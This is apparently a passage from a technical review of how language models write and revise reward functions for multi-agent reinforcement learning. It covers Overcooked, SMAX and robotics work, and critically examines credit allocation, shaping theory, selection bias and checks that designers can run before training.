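The loop is slow because the only way to evaluate a reward is to train with it. Li, Tan and Wang (2026) report in *Beyond Scripted Search* that a full search on robotics and power-grid tasks takes hundreds of hours. They also found that much of this effort is wasted. In searches on seven manipulation tasks, 77% of the 684 candidates neither improved on the best reward so far nor appeared in a later prompt.

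The paper's system keeps every result and lets a language-model agent choose what to examine before it writes the next candidate rewards. With the same number of candidates, its mean success rate on ten two-handed tasks was 29.9% higher than the average of earlier methods. The agent can read the recorded scores but cannot edit them or run the evaluation itself, so it can raise a score only by writing a better reward.

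### Why the shaping theorem does not cover event bonuses

Suppose a program gives a reward of 3 whenever a cook picks up a plate, and the cook can put the plate back. The cook then gains 3 each time it picks up the plate and puts it back. Without discounting, potential-based shaping sums to 0 over any path that returns to its starting state, so no potential can produce this bonus. The program could subtract 3 whenever the cook loses the plate, but it would have to do so for every way of losing it, including delivery and the end of the episode.

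Most event bonuses written as code have this form. They may still be harmless, because the necessity theorem guarantees only that such a bonus changes the equilibria in some game, which may not be the one being designed for. The designer therefore has to inspect the program and test it on the actual task.

### From one robot to a team

Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LAMARL*, use the language model only before training. Their task is for 30 simulated robots to spread evenly over a region shaped like a letter without colliding. The model writes a reward of 1 for a robot that is inside the region, has avoided its neighbours and has finished exploring for free space, and 0 otherwise. It also writes a simple policy that steers robots towards the region and away from each other. During training, each robot looks for the action a that maximises

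Q(a) − α(a − a_prior)²

where Q is the estimated return, a_prior is the action the simple policy would take, and α sets how strongly the robot should imitate it.

The imitation term can change what the robots learn even if the reward is perfect. If Q(a) = −(a − 1)², the best action is 1, but with a_prior = 0 and α = 1, the learner chooses 0.5.

The trained robots covered 58.4% of the region on average, about the same as a hand-designed controller (58.2%) and slightly more than robots trained with a hand-written reward (56.3%). But the robots with the hand-written reward had no policy to imitate, so this comparison doesn't show that the generated reward was better. When Zhu and colleagues removed the imitation term from their method, robots still collided and spaced themselves badly on the letters L and T after 4,000 episodes.

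The language model also reviews its own functions before training. Over 200 attempts, 68.5% of the generated functions had the same logic as a reference version. This share fell to 2.5% when the prompt left out ready-made helper functions, which contained much of the designer's work.

*CRAFT* (Choi, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) revises rewards after training, as Eureka does, and also divides the task into stages. For two robot arms lifting a pot, the stages might be to approach the handles, grip them and lift together. A language model writes a reward between 0 and 1 for each stage. A vision-language model then judges from images and position data whether the trained team has succeeded. If it has not, another prompt is used to get advice based on the learning curves of the reward's components.

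In one case, the arms failed to raise the pot by 5 centimetres. The reward for lifting was 80 times the squared height in metres, which is 0.2 at that height. The reward for keeping the pot level had a weight of 2, and a pot left on the table is already level. The revision removed the square, raised the lifting weight to 200 and halved the other weight, so lifting the pot 5 centimetres was worth 10 and keeping it level was worth 1. With the revised reward, the arms lifted the pot.

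CRAFT succeeded in 94.7% of pot-lifting trials, compared with 41.3% for a smaller version of Eureka's search. On a task where two four-legged robots had to use a seesaw, CRAFT succeeded in 59.3% of trials and the Eureka version in 15.0%. CRAFT did slightly worse on passing through a narrow gate, with 78.3% against 83.3%. These averages include only the best three of five attempts for each method, so they leave out some failures, including one CRAFT attempt at pot lifting that ended with a 0% success rate. When judging 35 trained policies, the vision-language model accepted none that failed but rejected 5 of the 12 that worked.

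CRAFT prompts the language model to write one reward for the whole team. The code therefore cannot give one robot's reward to another by mistake, but each robot's reward also depends on its partner's successes and failures.

*LLM-ALSO* (Wu, Zheng and Xiong, 2026) restricts the language model much more. The model cannot write code and only sets the strength and weights of a potential made from six hand-written features, such as progress towards food. The features can use a record of earlier events in the episode, such as failed attempts to collect food, so Wu and colleagues do not claim that their shaping leaves the best policies unchanged.

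They are more cautious here than the algebra requires. The shaping terms still cancel when the state includes a record of the past, if the record starts the same in every episode and the usual conditions on the final potential and changing weights hold. The remaining problem is that learners with a replay buffer store rewards computed with earlier weights.

LLM-ALSO is distinctive in how it tests changes. At two points in training, it makes seven copies of the team. Six continue with different weights proposed by the language model, and one continues unchanged. A fixed rule adopts new weights only if the copy using them clearly outperforms the unchanged one. In the run that Wu and colleagues show in detail, the rule adopted a change at the first point and rejected all six at the second.

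On the largest Level-Based Foraging map, MAPPO agents averaged 0.72 of the possible task reward over training with LLM-ALSO, compared with 0.42 without shaping and 0.58 with weights that a language model chose once. The differences were mostly small on the easier maps.

Part of the gain may come from selection. The reported LLM-ALSO run joins the segments that won each comparison, whereas the team whose weights were chosen once restarted from scratch after the search. In most settings, the diagnostic run, initial search and test copies also used more than five times as many steps as the final run.

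### A contract for reward programs

In work first released in March 2026 and revised in November, Urgun and Gungor let a language model write any bonuses for the two cooks in Overcooked, as long as each program satisfies a contract. The program must list its bonuses as separate named terms, keep them within fixed bounds, give the same output for the same input, and still run if the simulator leaves out some of the information.

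The task reward must also count exactly once. The program receives this reward as an input, so it could add the reward again as a bonus. A soup worth 20 would then count as 40, and every other term would carry less weight relative to the task reward than the designer intended.

If a program fails these checks because of a coding error, the language model receives the error message and has a limited number of attempts to repair it. Programs that pass go on to training, and the system then measures the incentives they created. The first measurement, payoff imbalance, compares the total bonuses S₁ and S₂ that the two cooks received:

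imbalance = |S₁ − S₂| / (|S₁| + |S₂|)

The first measure is 0 if both cooks received the same amount and 1 if one received everything. The second, incentive alignment, is the correlation between the two cooks' bonuses from step to step. This correlation is 1 if their bonuses always rise and fall together, and negative if one cook tends to gain when the other loses. Both results go into the prompt for the next generation of programs, so the language model can correct a one-sided reward as well as a broken one.

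Incentive alignment in this sense differs from an aligned reward, because the task reward does not appear in the formula. A program that gave both cooks a reward of 1 whenever either threw away a soup would have an imbalance of 0 and a correlation of 1. A good reward can also score badly on both measures. Difference rewards, for example, give the cooks unequal amounts if one contributes more.

Urgun and Gungor therefore use the measurements only as feedback. They train a new pair of cooks with each program and select the program whose cooks earn the highest task return, not counting the bonuses.

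Cooks trained with the simulator's built-in bonuses delivered 407 soups, all of them invalid. Delivering an unwanted soup earns nothing, but it frees the cook's hands to fill the pot and pick up soup again, and both actions earn bonuses. A search that selected programs by total reward could keep a program with bonuses like these, whereas selecting by task return would give it a score of 0.

In the March version, two generations of programs raised the task return from 32 to 55 and then 103 in Forced Coordination, the layout where one cook has to pass ingredients across a counter. In Coordination Ring, where the cooks move around a loop, it rose from 13 to 102 and then 153. (The 13 is probably a mistake, since the reported average of 0.15 soups at 20 points each would give 3.) The reported spreads cover only variation between evaluation episodes, not how much the results would change if the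 cooks were trained again.

The November revision compares the method with more alternatives. In Forced Coordination, its return was 87.2, compared with 65.6, 65.1 and 37.3 for three other conditions. At 20 points per soup, this is about 4.4 soups per episode, compared with 3.3, 3.3 and 1.9. After longer training, the gaps were smaller and uncertain. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the method learns faster with limited training than that it produces a better final policy.

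### The same total, divided differently

The revision also includes the credit-allocation experiment from the first section, which changed only how each bonus was divided between the cooks. The return in Forced Coordination was 65.6 when the cooks shared each bonus equally, but fell to 0.4, or about one soup in 50 episodes, when only the cook who performed the action received it.

The arithmetic of a handover explains how this can happen. Suppose that early in training, an ingredient passed across the counter ends up in the pot 20% of the time and leads to a delivered soup 0.1% of the time. Each cook receives half of the 20 points for a soup. If the cooks also share the bonus of 3 for filling the pot, passing an ingredient is worth

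0.2 × 1.5 + 0.001 × 10 = 0.31

to the cook who passes it. If the whole bonus goes to the cook at the pot, passing is worth only 0.01. The first cook then has almost no reason to learn to pass ingredients, and without ingredients the second cook can't earn the bonus either.

Both programs give the team the same total reward for every event, so a test that uses only the total cannot detect this problem. This applies to tests of the reward's size, of how many times the task reward counts, and of whether a potential is present.

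Testing on a team-sum learner would not reveal the problem either, because the learner learns the same thing from both programs. A designer who ran only this test might conclude that the division of rewards doesn't matter, then use the worse program on a learner with separate rewards and see the team fail.

Splitting bonuses equally doesn't work well in every team. In a team of 50, each agent would receive one fiftieth of every bonus, mostly for its teammates' actions, which would bring back the noise that difference rewards are meant to remove. The experiment shows that the cook who supplies the ingredients needs some of the credit, but it used only one layout with two cooks, so it can't establish how much.

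### One program for several scenarios

A reward program would be more useful if the designer could reuse it when the task changes instead of running a new search. *GARDEN* (Urgun, 2026) tested such reuse by developing one program on three scenarios, freezing it, and using it to train new teams on two others. It ran this test once in Overcooked and once in SMAX, a simulator of battles similar to those in StarCraft.

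The language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, could read the simulator's code, write its own analyses of how agents behaved and run up to two trial trainings for each candidate reward. In one Overcooked kitchen, its analysis showed that the cooks never used the second pot. The model then drafted a reward that, among other changes, gave both cooks part of the credit for cooking, and the average number of deliveries rose from nine to twelve.

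In one SMAX battle, a team trained with an early draft won only 22 of 256 games. The language model then removed a penalty that each soldier received for its own death, kept a shared reward for preserving the team and changed several other terms. A team trained with the revised draft won 238 games. When only the soldier that dies is penalized, each soldier has a reason to hang back while others fight, so this may be another credit problem. However, the other changes could also explain the improvement, as could chance, since each draft had only one training run.

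A fixed rule chose the program with the highest average improvement over the built-in reward from six candidates. Choosing the best of several noisy results makes the winner look better than it is. If six programs were equally good and random variation had a standard deviation of 10 points, the best would appear about 13 points better than its true value. Urgun avoids this bias by reporting results from ten new training runs on scenarios not used in the selection.

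The table shows the percentage of battles won in the two new SMAX scenarios. The two middle columns are for searches that used the same number of candidates and trial trainings but gave the language model less information.

| New scenario | Built-in reward | Eureka-style feedback | Fixed report | GARDEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 marines against 11 | 27.3 | 87.6 | 91.2 | 96.1 |
| 10 random units against 10 | 74.6 | 70.8 | 77.1 | 83.6 |

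In Overcooked, the frozen program raised the task return by 58.2% in Forced Coordination and by 52.5% in Counter Circuit, a kitchen built around a central counter. If the training runs are independent, the published standard errors give 95% confidence intervals of roughly 42% to 75% and 16% to 89%. The built-in reward was a weak baseline here because it goes only to the cook who acts and because it stayed at full strength throughout training, although the simulator's standard settings phase it out.

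GARDEN's advantage over the other two searches is less certain. Urgun ran each search only once, so the ten training runs do not show whether repeating a search would have produced an equally good program. GARDEN also made 155 calls to the language model, while the other two made 18 each. Urgun had already looked at one of the two new SMAX scenarios in pilot experiments.

Urgun states that "no transfer guarantee is implied". No such guarantee is possible for event bonuses in general, because the same bonus can be harmless or misleading depending on the reward on the alternative route, as the three-state game behind the necessity theorem showed. A new kitchen layout can change the value of a shortcut in the same way, even if the reward program stays the same.

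### Can language replace reward engineering?

*The End of Reward Engineering* (Su, Sun and Yu, 2026) argues that writing rewards by hand is becoming obsolete, for three reasons. First, language expresses what people want better than a weighted sum does, because a phrase such as "collaborate efficiently" implies sensible division of work and smooth handovers. Second, language models can revise a reward when agents exploit it, without waiting for an engineer. Third, people can read and approve a goal written in plain language, which makes it easier to keep agents in line with human intentions.

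They acknowledge that language models can write plausible but unsafe rewards, that instructions are ambiguous and that most demonstrations involve few agents. They propose five experiments and state which results would count against their position. They have not run these experiments, but the work described here is relevant to most of them.

The first would compare generated rewards with expert ones on difficult team tasks. The generated programs beat the built-in rewards in Overcooked and SMAX, but Su and colleagues warn that a weak expert reward would make this comparison misleading. Overcooked's built-in reward was weak, since it led to 407 invalid soups.

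The second concerns transfer. They expect one description to work across different numbers of agents and even different domains, with the language model writing new code for each. GARDEN passed a test that was stricter in one respect, because the code stayed the same. But the code transferred only from one kitchen to another or from one battle to another, and each of these domains needed a separate program.

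The evidence on changing rewards during training is mixed. Keddouri and colleagues found that letting a language model reset the weights before every episode helped in one task but badly hurt performance in another. LLM-ALSO avoided such failures by testing every proposal against an unchanged copy. Su and colleagues say that frequent changes may destabilise learning, but the tests that prevent this are also a form of reward engineering.

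The proposed scaling tests would use up to 50 agents. LAMARL trained 30 robots with one short reward, which supports the idea that the reward code need not grow with the team. Its designers still had to write the helper functions and change the critic by hand to handle a large group.

The credit experiment is the strongest evidence against the claim that language preserves what the designer wants. "Reward the cooks for putting ingredients into the pot" describes both programs equally well, yet one led to a return of 65.6 and the other to 0.4. A more precise sentence could specify how to divide the bonus, but the designer would first have to know from reward engineering that the division matters.

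Language models now do much of the writing and adjusting of individual reward terms. In all of these systems, people still define the task reward, choose what the model can observe, write the contract and decide how to select the winner.

### What a designer can check before training

Several properties of a reward program can be tested on recorded or scripted episodes, without training anyone:

| Property | Test | What can still go wrong |
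|---|---|---|
| Task reward counted once | Raise the task reward by 1 and check that the team's total rises by 1 | The task reward itself may leave something out |
| Bounds | Add up the largest possible bonuses over an episode | A small bonus may still reward a useless event |
| Potential form | Look for potentials that reproduce the bonuses | The team may settle on a poor equilibrium |
| Credit allocation | List what each agent receives for each event | The agents may not learn well from that division |

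The limit on bonuses should apply to the whole episode, because a bonus of at most 0.1 per step can still add up to 40 over 400 steps, which is worth as much as two soups. A whole-episode limit gives a weak guarantee. If each agent's bonuses always total between 0 and B, they can change the difference in return between two policies by at most B. An agent that can't gain by changing its policy under the new reward can therefore gain at most B by changing it under the old one, so every equilibrium of the changed game is within B of being an equilibrium of the original. When a soup is worth 20, this guarantee is useful with B = 1 but nearly worthless with B = 40.

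One can test whether a bonus is potential-based by solving linear equations for the unknown potentials. Each recorded step gives one equation, since the bonus must fit the shaping formula there and both the bonus and γ are known. Φ must be 0 at the end of the episode. If the equations have no solution, the bonus is not potential-based. A solution shows only that the bonus fits the formula on the recorded steps, and the program may behave differently elsewhere. A safer approach is to let the language model write only Φ and have fixed code calculate the bonus. The bonus then has the right form in every state, provided that the fixed code handles the last step correctly and nothing clips the result afterwards.

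The designer should run this test on each agent's bonus separately, because the sum of two bonuses can be potential-based even when neither bonus is. Suppose one cook in a kitchen receives 3 for an event and the other loses 3. The bonuses always sum to 0, which matches a potential of 0 everywhere, but each cook's incentives have changed.

For credit allocation, a scripted handover is enough to show that the cook who supplies an ingredient receives no reward. This test takes seconds and would have flagged the program that returned 0.4. Alignment between each agent's reward and the task reward is harder to check before training, because a useful handover and a useless one both earn a task reward of 0 at that step, and the difference appears only in what the team does later.

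Training is also the only way to find out whether agents will discover the rewarded events, how fast they will learn and which equilibrium they will reach. These outcomes depend on the learning algorithm as well as the reward program, so the trial runs should use the same learner as the final training. They should also use several random seeds, because a single run can make a poor reward look good.

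A policy with a high task return can still have problems. In the pot-lifting task, some policies found by Eureka's search succeeded by twisting the arms around the pot and handles, in positions that Choi and colleagues consider hard to transfer to real robots. The task score measured only whether the pot was high enough and level. In a separate test, Ma and colleagues replaced the automatic feedback with a person's written comments on how a simulated humanoid ran. The new policy was slightly slower than the one with the best automatic reward, but most of the 20 people who compared videos preferred it.
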